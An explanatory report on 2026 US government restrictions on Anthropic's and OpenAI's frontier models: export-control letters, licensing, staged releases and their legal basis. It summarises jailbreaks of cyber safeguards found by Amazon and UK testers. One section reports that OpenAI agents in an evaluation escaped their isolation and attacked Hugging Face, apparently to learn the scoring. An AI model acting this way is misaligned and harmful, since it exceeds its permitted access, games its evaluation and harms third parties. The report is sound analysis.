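Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday, 9 June. Fable 5 was the public version. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners received it, for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 relied partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would, in theory, reach only other harmless tasks.

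Government testers, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations had examined Fable 5 before its release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had also approved the launch, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Officials do not appear to have confirmed this, and no law required their approval.

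On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned senior officials about a jailbreak, a way to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks that Fable 5 was supposed to withhold. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s*, wrote that it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative or at the White House's request. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had a lot to lose if the warning hurt Anthropic.

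Amodei and senior officials then spoke several times by phone. Amodei argued that Amazon had found a narrow gap, and Bessent reportedly told him he was making a bad decision. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received a letter signed by Lutnick. A source familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull its newest model.

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story republished by News Times.

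The letter did not prohibit Americans from using the models. But to keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to check the nationality of its users in a single evening, and it put their number at hundreds of millions. Commerce therefore took the models away from domestic customers by using a power that applies only to exports. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

### Eighteen days of talks

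Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, and they met Commerce officials on Monday, 15 June. The two sides talked almost daily after that. By Thursday, Anthropic's executives had sent Lutnick a proposal that promised closer cooperation with the White House and quicker fixes, according to GMT8 Press (2026).

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It allowed more than 100 U.S. institutions, including companies and government agencies, to use Mythos 5 again, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. Under the main terms, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 did not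 change.

Officials thus restored Mythos 5 first. It had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it was limited to a short list of known users, while Fable 5 was open to the public. Read literally, the letter let Anthropic's foreign employees work on Mythos 5 but not on Fable 5, even though Fable 5 was the version whose safeguards needed repair.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. He wrote on X that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The word "approve" seems inconsistent with the June order, which disclaimed any preclearance requirement.

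The details of the third letter come mainly from *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a company suing over the controls.

| | 12 June | 26 June | 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Tom Brown, chief compute officer | Tom Brown |
| Mythos 5 | Licence needed for every foreign national and destination | No licence needed for listed organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's | No licence needed |
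| Fable 5 | Licence needed for every foreign national and destination | No change | No licence needed |
| Stated grounds | Unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | "Significant progress" in the talks and adequate safeguards for the listed partners | A new evaluation of the diversion risk, and Anthropic's commitments |
| What Lutnick reserved | Controls stay until BIS revises or rescinds them | The right to change the list at any time and to adjust the controls | The right to reimpose controls |

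### Two accounts of the flaw

The administration's most detailed public account came from David Sacks, who by then co-chaired the president's council of science and technology advisers. On 13 June, Sacks wrote on X that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had broken the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the full cyber capabilities of Mythos. He wrote that officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the administration then "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Sacks thought a bypass that let someone operate a cyberweapon was almost certainly serious, and he accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

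Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reproduced the start of the post, in which Sacks said the account came from conversations with people inside and outside government. The account was therefore second-hand, though Sacks was well placed to hear the administration's side.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the shutdown, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company said a demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. It also said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic argued that if officials recalled every model with a flaw this small, no frontier lab could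 release anything new.

Both sides say Amodei kept Fable 5 online because he thought the flaw was minor. Senior officials told Politico they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them, while the source who spoke to Nolan said nobody had told the company of a national security threat beforehand. Both accounts could be true if the two sides discussed the bypass as a technical problem on the calls, but the second is hard to accept in full because a Treasury secretary was on the line.

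In any case, Anthropic had very little time. The person close to the company who spoke to Reuters said the administration first contacted it that same Friday. The eventual repair involved training a new classifier, which Anthropic completed during the talks, so on Friday afternoon "fix it or withdraw it" probably left withdrawal as the only option.

Anthropic has better evidence on how serious the flaw was. It later tested whether other models could reproduce the results in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which Anthropic's first statement did not mention. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. More than 80 security executives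 and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting the company.

These tests suggest that the results Amazon's researchers obtained would have given an attacker nothing new, but they don't show the most that someone could have obtained with the same method. Fable 5 has the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards, so a gap in them that yields trivial results on easy code might yield more harmful results on harder code than the same gap in a weaker model would. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it published no results for harder targets, and Amazon's report is not public.

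The government's own testers appear to have sided with Anthropic, at least by the end. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers examined both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). If both statements are accurate, either CAISI changed its mind during the talks or officials were worried about something besides the safeguards.

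Concern about China may have been one reason for the letter. Semafor's sources said officials suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, though it was unclear what evidence they had. Semafor also reported U.S. concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close ties to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern would explain why the letter also restricted Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, when the jailbreak affected Fable 5. However, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House never raised Chinese access to Mythos when discussing the jailbreak, and that the company blocks use of its products from inside China.

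Officials also had to explain why they restricted only Anthropic. One told Axios that no other model on the market exceeded Mythos's capability level, and that any future model above that level would have to go through the government before release. This explanation is coherent, but it concerns the model's capability, which patching one jailbreak doesn't reduce. Others suspected a link to the Pentagon's decision to designate the company a supply chain risk. Sacks denied any connection, but Hegseth publicly welcomed the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right. The evidence doesn't settle whether hostility toward Anthropic affected the decision to impose the controls.

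### How an is-informed letter works

A private is-informed letter subjects one company to the kind of licence requirement that BIS usually imposes by published rule. The requirement takes effect immediately. The company can apply for a licence, but ignoring the letter is a violation.

According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, often before it publishes a broader rule. Those letters usually concerned particular counterparties, while the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person in the world.

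Kessler told the House committee that BIS does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments to send an is-informed letter, though those departments review licence applications. Commerce can therefore impose a licence requirement more easily than it can grant a licence. Anthropic does not appear to have obtained a licence in June. An individual licence would not have suited a service with so many users, and Lutnick changed the requirement instead.

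Lutnick cited two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out.

The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act. It allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security, and gives informing a person of a licence requirement as an example. This supports Commerce's choice of a letter. But section 4817 also provides for an interagency process, with public notice and comment, to identify those technologies. Kessler confirmed that the letter had no interagency review. The *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office asked whether Commerce had followed the statutory process.

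The second, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence for a specific export when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. A model that can find software flaws would obviously interest such users. It is less clear how the regulation justifies requiring a licence for a hospital in Britain. Commerce could answer that a user anywhere might pass on access or results, but that risk exists with almost any useful technology. If it were enough to require a licence, the list of countries would hardly limit the regulation.

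### Deemed exports

Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's country. If an engineer from India on a work visa reads controlled chip designs in a California office, the employer may need the same licence as if it had sent the designs to India. U.S. citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons under the rule.

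This is why the letter applied to Anthropic's own employees. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology controls in the Biden administration, said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that the administration had generally exempted controls on emerging technology from the deemed-export rule because it worried about the effect on American businesses. Frontier labs employ many foreign researchers, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) pointed out that such a control could even exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

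### Whether using a hosted model is an export

When a customer sends a request to Fable 5, the model runs in a data centre and the answer is sent back. The customer never receives the model, so for this to count as an export, Commerce has to identify something the customer does receive. Rozenshtein distinguishes three candidates, which cover very different groups of people.

| What counts as the export | Whom a control would reach | Main difficulty for Commerce |
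|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who handle them, and anyone who gets a copy | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who obtain information for a controlled item | The letter did not identify any such item |
| Access to the running model | Every foreign user | BIS had long treated remote use of software as something other than an export |

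Only the last theory supports a ban on all foreign use. Mayer Brown interprets the letter as adopting that theory, and notes that it is contrary to BIS's long-standing position on hosted software, reflected in three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and the opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026. An agency can change its interpretation, but companies would normally expect it to announce and explain the change.

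A 2016 BIS rule creates a similar problem. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the agency's explanation that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release of technology, and that potential access isn't a release either. Someone who chats with Fable 5 doesn't see its weights, architecture or source code even briefly.

The regulations also distinguish source code, which programmers write and people can read, from object code, the converted form that computers run. Giving source code to a foreign person in the United States can be a deemed export, but giving that person object code is not, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source from it. By analogy, giving a foreign user access to a model shouldn't count as a release just because the user might learn something about the model from its answers. The analogy is weaker for users abroad,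 because sending object code out of the country is an export, but Anthropic sent those users no code of either kind.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to technology covered by its regulations. The bill suggests that many members thought BIS lacked this power. This is only modest evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency arguably has, and this one had not become law when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

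The Harvard Law Review mentions another possible defence, an exception for widely disseminated software. This defence seems weaker because Anthropic had made a service widely available but kept the software to itself. Anthropic would also struggle to argue both that the model had never left its servers and that it had already published the model.

### Commerce's best case

Commerce would probably do best to argue first that the model's answers can contain controlled technology. Export regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Some hacking tools are controlled items, so instructions for building one could be controlled technology, and a foreign user would plainly receive those instructions in the model's answer. This argument doesn't depend on treating access to the model as an export.

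If the safeguards have a flaw, Anthropic can't be sure which answers will contain controlled information or which users are foreign. Commerce could argue that the only reliable precaution is to require a licence for the whole service until the company fixes the flaw.

Commerce could add that a chat service may let others copy the model's abilities through distillation, in which a developer asks a strong model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that Chinese labs such as DeepSeek do this to its models. The older advisory opinions dealt with cloud computing at a time when hosted software mostly processed a customer's own data. A model that supplies expert knowledge on request is arguably different. Commerce would also benefit because judges defer to the government on national security and export controls are exempt from ordinary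 review.

This is a respectable argument for some kind of control, but it has trouble supporting the one that Lutnick chose:

- The letter restricted the two models as a whole and didn't name the controlled items that their answers might help someone build.
- Distillation takes a huge number of requests. A cap on each account's use, or closer monitoring of heavy users, would address it with much less disruption.
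- If Anthropic's tests are right, a Chinese military hacker could already get the information in Amazon's report from a Chinese model. Withholding Fable 5 would not have kept it from that person.
- The argument about faulty safeguards applies to Fable 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design and went to partners that Anthropic had selected, so Commerce would need separate evidence that one of them was a risk.

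Commerce had its strongest case for controlling the model weights. The Diffusion Rule's control on weights was still in effect, though unenforced, but it would not have affected people who only used the models online.

Legal commentary became more sceptical once the letter was public. Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter's legal basis was known, found the authority plausible on its face but doubted that it covered remote use. Harvard Law Review, which had the text, called the legal support "novel and uncertain". Mayer Brown accepted that concern about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis but found no precedent for imposing a worldwide requirement because of it.

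Anthropic might have argued that the letter didn't apply to ordinary customers, because it required a licence only for exports and using a model remotely isn't an export. To test that argument, Anthropic would have had to leave the models online and risk prosecution. The uncertainty therefore helped Commerce during the talks, whatever a court might have decided.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

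Anthropic did not sue over the letter, although it was already suing the Pentagon. It had confidentially filed to go public a few weeks earlier, and it may have expected talks to bring the models back sooner than a judge would.

Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) suggested that Amodei's writing might have hampered a lawsuit. In an essay earlier that month, he had argued that the government should be able to block a model if a third-party assessment found unacceptable risks in any of four areas, including cybersecurity. Officials could portray Amazon's report as such an assessment. But Amodei had also asked for protection against arbitrary decisions, and his essay could not give Commerce a power that Congress had withheld.

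Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, California, sued instead. It makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June, Legion asked the federal district court in Washington to set the directive aside and announced that it would also seek an order blocking enforcement while the case was pending. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

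Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, and that the shutdown had cut off access to Fable 5 that its contract guaranteed (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). It also invoked the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main statute behind U.S. sanctions, which protects the free flow of "informational materials". The two provisions Lutnick cited are not part of that act, so Legion may have wanted to prevent the government from falling back on it. The Treasury has used the act to restrict some cloud services for Russia.

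Legion had a more concrete injury than most outsiders to the Nvidia and AMD deal. It could name the day it lost the service, and the directive clearly covered its Canadian developers. Anthropic cut off Legion's American staff only to comply with the letter, so it would have been awkward for the government to reply that Anthropic, not Commerce, had cut them off.

No judge ruled on any of this. The controls ended a week after Legion filed its lawsuit. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane. Legion could have tried to continue, because courts sometimes decide a dispute that the government has ended voluntarily if officials might repeat their actions, and Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls. But a customer that has its service back has little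 reason to keep paying for a lawsuit. The next company to receive such a letter will therefore have no ruling to rely on about whether access to a model is an export.

### What Anthropic undertook

Anthropic made one concession before the controls ended, which was to train a new classifier that blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming and sends them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fox Business noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials to withdraw the controls.

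The promises about future conduct come from three documents. Lutnick's letters describe them briefly, while Anthropic's post of 30 June has more detail.

| Undertaking | Where it appears | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the "Covered Models" | Letter of 26 June | What the protocols contain |
| Detect and address security risks proactively | Letter of 30 June | Which risks, and how quickly |
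| Work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future model releases | Letter of 30 June | Whether Anthropic may release a model that officials object to |
| Inform the government of malicious activity | Letter of 30 June | What counts, and how soon Anthropic must report it |
| Give officials expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the testers | Anthropic's post | How early, who decides which models qualify, and whether the release must wait for results |
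| Investigate significant jailbreaks and misuse quickly and notify officials; share new safeguards and advance copies of threat reports; join GOLD EAGLE | Anthropic's post | What is significant, and which agencies get the information |
| Create teams for joint research and supply a "significant" amount of computing power | Anthropic's post | How much, and for how long |
| Help develop a voluntary security and testing standard for the industry | Anthropic's post | Who would set it, and when |

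In the 26 June letter, the commitment on protocols covered the "Covered Models", apparently Mythos 5 and Fable 5. By the second letter, four days later, Commerce had used a concern about those models to extend the commitment to future releases.

It is harder to tell how much else the government gained. Anthropic acknowledged that its list combined existing work with new proposals, and it had been giving government testers early access since 2024. The offers of staff and computing power appear to be new, but their value is unclear without figures. In the post, Anthropic also repeated its request for "strong regulation" that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

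The main change may be the penalty Anthropic could face for breaking its commitments. The testing agreements with CAISI carry no known penalty, and the June order contains none. But in the 30 June letter, Lutnick reserved the right to consider reimposing export controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", which included cooperating with voluntary testing.

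Kessler suggested in July that other labs should draw a similar conclusion. When a member of Congress asked how the government could compel the next lab to come forward, Kessler replied that companies knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Few officials have come closer to saying publicly that a developer could face consequences for staying out of the June order's framework.

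Lutnick said in September that Anthropic had "done what we asked" and was "back on the right side", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

Spencer Fane found that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and does not guarantee notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic doubts that any developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so another like the one that started the dispute is likely. Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale that would rate a jailbreak's severity by how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. Anthropic says the jailbreak Amazon found would score very low on added capability. But Commerce has not publicly committed to any such scale, and Lutnick could treat another minor jailbreak as a change in circumstances.

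## The delayed release of GPT-5.6 and the launches that followed

In late June 2026, less than two weeks after Commerce's letter took Anthropic's models offline, ONCD and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of customers that the government had approved. OpenAI complied, though the White House had issued no order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. About 20 organisations got access on 26 June, and the public got it on 9 July.

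### Why officials asked and why OpenAI agreed

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: Sol (the most capable), Terra (cheaper) and Luna (the fastest and cheapest). According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 with the government for a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked with officials at the White House in early June. The company knew it might have to release the models in stages but did not expect that each customer would need officials' approval. On Wednesday, 24 June, Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

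A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that it was not becoming more interventionist in general. OpenAI's figures partly support this account. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, using only about a third as much output, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks.

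The explanation works less well for Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows that Luna did worse on the company's internal hacking challenges than GPT-5.5, which was already public. If capability was the concern, officials had little reason to delay Luna. They may have wanted to check the safeguards of the whole GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI rated every model in the family "High" for cyber capability, one level below its top rating of "Critical".

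OpenAI said publicly that it agreed because a limited preview was the best way to reach a wide release within weeks. It also said it wanted to help the administration develop the framework under the June order and "a repeatable process for future model releases". But it argued that government control of access should not "become the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. Altman objected more narrowly on X, saying that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", according to the cybersecurity news site teiss.

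OpenAI's explanation makes sense only if the company expected that refusing would delay the release longer than the preview did. It had a recent example in Fable 5, which was still offline that week. Nobody has reported that officials threatened OpenAI with similar controls, and the company had been working with them on the release since before the letter to Anthropic. But a company in OpenAI's position would have considered the possibility even if no one mentioned it.

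The delay was only six days shorter than the shutdown of Fable 5, which was offline from 12 June to 1 July. OpenAI still fared better than Anthropic, because it never had to take a model away from paying customers and received no letter reserving the right to do so later.

### Approval customer by customer

Accounts of how officials chose the first users differ in tone. According to The Information, Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI's public post mentioned only partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that, according to the company, OpenAI shared names and the government gave feedback.

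All three could describe the same process if the feedback could include a refusal. It isn't public whether officials turned anyone down, what criteria they used or which office made the final decision. OpenAI did not disclose the names or even the types of the approved organisations, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

The size of the group is also hard to explain. On the day the preview began, Lutnick allowed more than 100 institutions to use Anthropic's Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards by design. Anthropic had spent two weeks negotiating by then and already had a list of Project Glasswing partners, so officials may have had more time to check its customers. OpenAI expected to add companies the following week.

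Some organisations apparently lost access they already had. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* quotes a post in which Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, praised Sol after its public release and mentioned a period when "we lost access to 5.6". Browne did not say why, but the restriction is the obvious explanation.

Whether the restriction made anyone safer depends on who would have used the models in those 13 days. OpenAI maintained that Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. If so, the delay probably hurt defenders more than attackers. Officials could answer that they could not know whether this was true until their own testers had finished.

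### What happened during the preview

Axios reported in *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* that CAISI did the testing and that OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions. Transformer found that CAISI was only peripherally involved in that summer's restrictions. These accounts can both be correct, because CAISI could have tested the model without deciding whether to restrict it. On the day of the public launch, Altman told CNBC (2026) that the officials OpenAI had worked with were Lutnick, Bessent and Cairncross.

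Altman also gave the best available description of the process. When the testers found something, OpenAI would either agree that it was a problem and propose a fix, or argue that the behaviour was desirable. He said OpenAI "made many changes through the process" and called the government's technical ability impressive. He did not identify any of the changes, so it is unclear from the interview whether CAISI found serious gaps in the safeguards or many small ones, or how often OpenAI persuaded the testers to drop a request.

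The system card, which OpenAI published the same day, never mentions CAISI, although the card for GPT-5.5 had a section on the centre's cyber tests. It reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, though they also inconvenience some harmless users. Officials might have requested this change, but OpenAI doesn't attribute it to them, and it was already describing the safeguards as its most robust when the preview began.

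The card reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. The earlier card had listed one success in ten for GPT-5.5. The private lab Irregular measured a smaller improvement. It judged Sol's offensive abilities to be on a par with GPT-5.5's or slightly stronger. Sol's average success rate on Irregular's long attack scenarios was 28%, about three percentage points higher than GPT-5.5's.

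The British institute also tested the safeguards over several rounds while OpenAI repaired them. In every round it found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks, often within hours, and these seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one before the launch, but the institute expected to find similar ones with further testing.

These results are hard to reconcile with the treatment of Fable 5, which Commerce had forced offline over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered narrow. The cases did differ in some relevant ways. The British testers could see the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and the labels its classifiers assigned, which a real attacker could not. OpenAI also fixed the problems before the public had the model, whereas Amodei had kept Fable 5 online. Even so, a safeguard that testers defeat in every round could not meet a standard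 of no serious jailbreaks. If U.S. officials knew of the British results, they seem to have given more weight to how OpenAI responded to problems than to whether problems remained.

### Who gave the go-ahead

On Tuesday, 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch. OpenAI announced that night that the models would be public on Thursday. *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reported that the company itself said it had received a green light from U.S. government leadership.

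A White House official disputed this, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted." The official said the companies alone decide when to release a model and how widely. The official also cited the June order's disclaimer of any licensing requirement and described all testing and meetings as voluntary.

Both sides may be right in a narrow sense. No law required OpenAI to get permission, so officials had none to grant, but one of them could still have told the company that the government had no further objections. The official's broader claim is less believable. OpenAI had said publicly that it disliked the arrangement, and it probably would not have limited its launch to about 20 customers if the decision had been entirely its own.

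None of these accounts mentions a written decision. Anthropic's three letters at least named a statute, listed the company's commitments and described when controls might return. OpenAI apparently has no such document, so it can't point to a condition it has met if officials raise the same concern about its next model. A customer left off the list would have had less to challenge than Legion LegalTech did, since the White House maintains that the government made no decision.

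Shortly before the launch, news reports claimed that OpenAI had proposed that the government take a 5% stake in the company. Altman told CNBC that the reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies" and that there was no connection between government equity in AI companies and the right approach to regulating them. Nobody appears to have shown that the proposal affected the release, but without published criteria for a go-ahead, neither OpenAI nor the administration could easily prove that it had no effect.

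Some observers concluded from the delay of GPT-5.6 that the government had not singled out Anthropic. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treated the request to OpenAI as a sign that the policy now applied to the whole industry. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, gave a similar account and complained of an "informal" licensing regime "with no consistent rules" (quoted by Roytburg and Nolan). The delay weakens the theory that hostility toward Anthropic fully explains the government's actions, since OpenAI, which was on good terms with the administration, also had to wait. It is weaker evidence of a settled policy, because officials sent Anthropic an export-control letter but made a request to OpenAI, and they improvised the terms both times.

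### GPT-6 Astra

Altman expected the next release to be "much smoother". OpenAI's next major launch, GPT-6 Astra, came on 3 September 2026, about a month after the White House finished the framework under the June order.

Astra should have been a more obvious candidate for review than GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability. With suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Sol had not produced a complete working attack of this kind in OpenAI's tests.

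OpenAI again used a staged release for GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations in the company's Daybreak Access programme got the model first, and that paying ChatGPT users and developers would get it "in the coming days". Only a small group of trusted testers could use its most powerful cyber capabilities. OpenAI had earlier slowed the release to add safety testing after determining that the model might reach the Critical level. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the first stage was meant to let businesses fix vulnerabilities.

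| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 9 June 2026 | 26 June 2026 | 3 September 2026 |
| Government access before public release | Yes | Yes, with CAISI testing during the preview | Not mentioned in OpenAI's safety overview |
| Limited period | None at launch; offline from 12 June to 1 July | 13 days | "Coming days", as planned at launch |
| First users | The public | About 20 organisations approved by the government | Organisations in OpenAI's own access programme |
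| Who limited access | Commerce, after launch | OpenAI, at the government's request | OpenAI; the overview mentions no request |
| Reported approval | Yes, by a person close to Anthropic | Yes, by OpenAI; the White House denies giving permission | Not mentioned in the overview |

The Astra launch has two plausible explanations, which would look much the same from outside. OpenAI may have chosen the stages itself under its own safety policy, with little or no government involvement. Or the review may have moved into the framework, where a lab and officials can agree on partners and dates before the public hears about the model.

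OpenAI's overview doesn't mention a review, but that is weak evidence that none took place. The GPT-5.6 card doesn't mention CAISI, even though CAISI tested that model. The government was also still clearing partners in September. The last of the withheld messages naming cleared partners is dated 17 September, two weeks after Astra's launch, and could concern Astra, another lab's model, or new users for an older model.

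Three launches by two companies are too few to show whether review has become routine. The table leaves out other important releases since August, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Google's Gemini 4 and Amazon's Ergo, any of which may have been reviewed. Ergo would be an especially useful comparison because anyone can download its weights. If the framework exempts open models, as Axios's sources reported, any review of Ergo would have had to happen outside it.

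The public doesn't know whether the framework requires a review of every model update or only of major launches. In August OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with new versions of Sol and Luna, which it gave the same risk ratings and safeguards as the July versions. Labs often update their models this way, and each update can change what a model will do. Reviewing only major launches would miss some of these changes, but reviewing every update could delay routine fixes.

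### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, between the two OpenAI launches, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that the agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We’re in the ‘AGI Era’ With Release of GPT-6 Astra* noted that the model was unreleased and that OpenAI's staff reportedly did not notice for about a week.

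The incident exposed a gap in the arrangements officials had been negotiating, which concentrated on who gets a model and when. The 30-day period in the June order depends on a planned release to trusted partners. A model that a lab uses only internally may have no such release, so a review could start too late or not at all. Restricting the first customers to 20 approved companies would have made no difference either, because the incident involved no customers.

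OpenAI tightened its internal controls before it released Astra. It isolated its development systems more strictly, encrypted the saved copies of models and began monitoring everything the models do, including their written reasoning. It also introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it internally. OpenAI presents these measures as precautions for a more capable model. They would also be sensible responses to the break-in, but OpenAI doesn't mention it or any request from officials, so the measures are not evidence that the government asked for more.

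It is therefore unclear whether the break-in changed what federal officials asked of OpenAI. They could have made demands in private, as they did over GPT-5.6 until Altman's memo became public. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI can contest that claim before a judge, which it could not do with the federal request to delay GPT-5.6.

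## The request to pause cryptography research

In autumn 2026 the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps digital information secret, The New York Times reported on 3 December. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency also wanted to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with it. The request concerned what a lab's staff may study, even if the results never become part of a product.

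### What the NSA asked for

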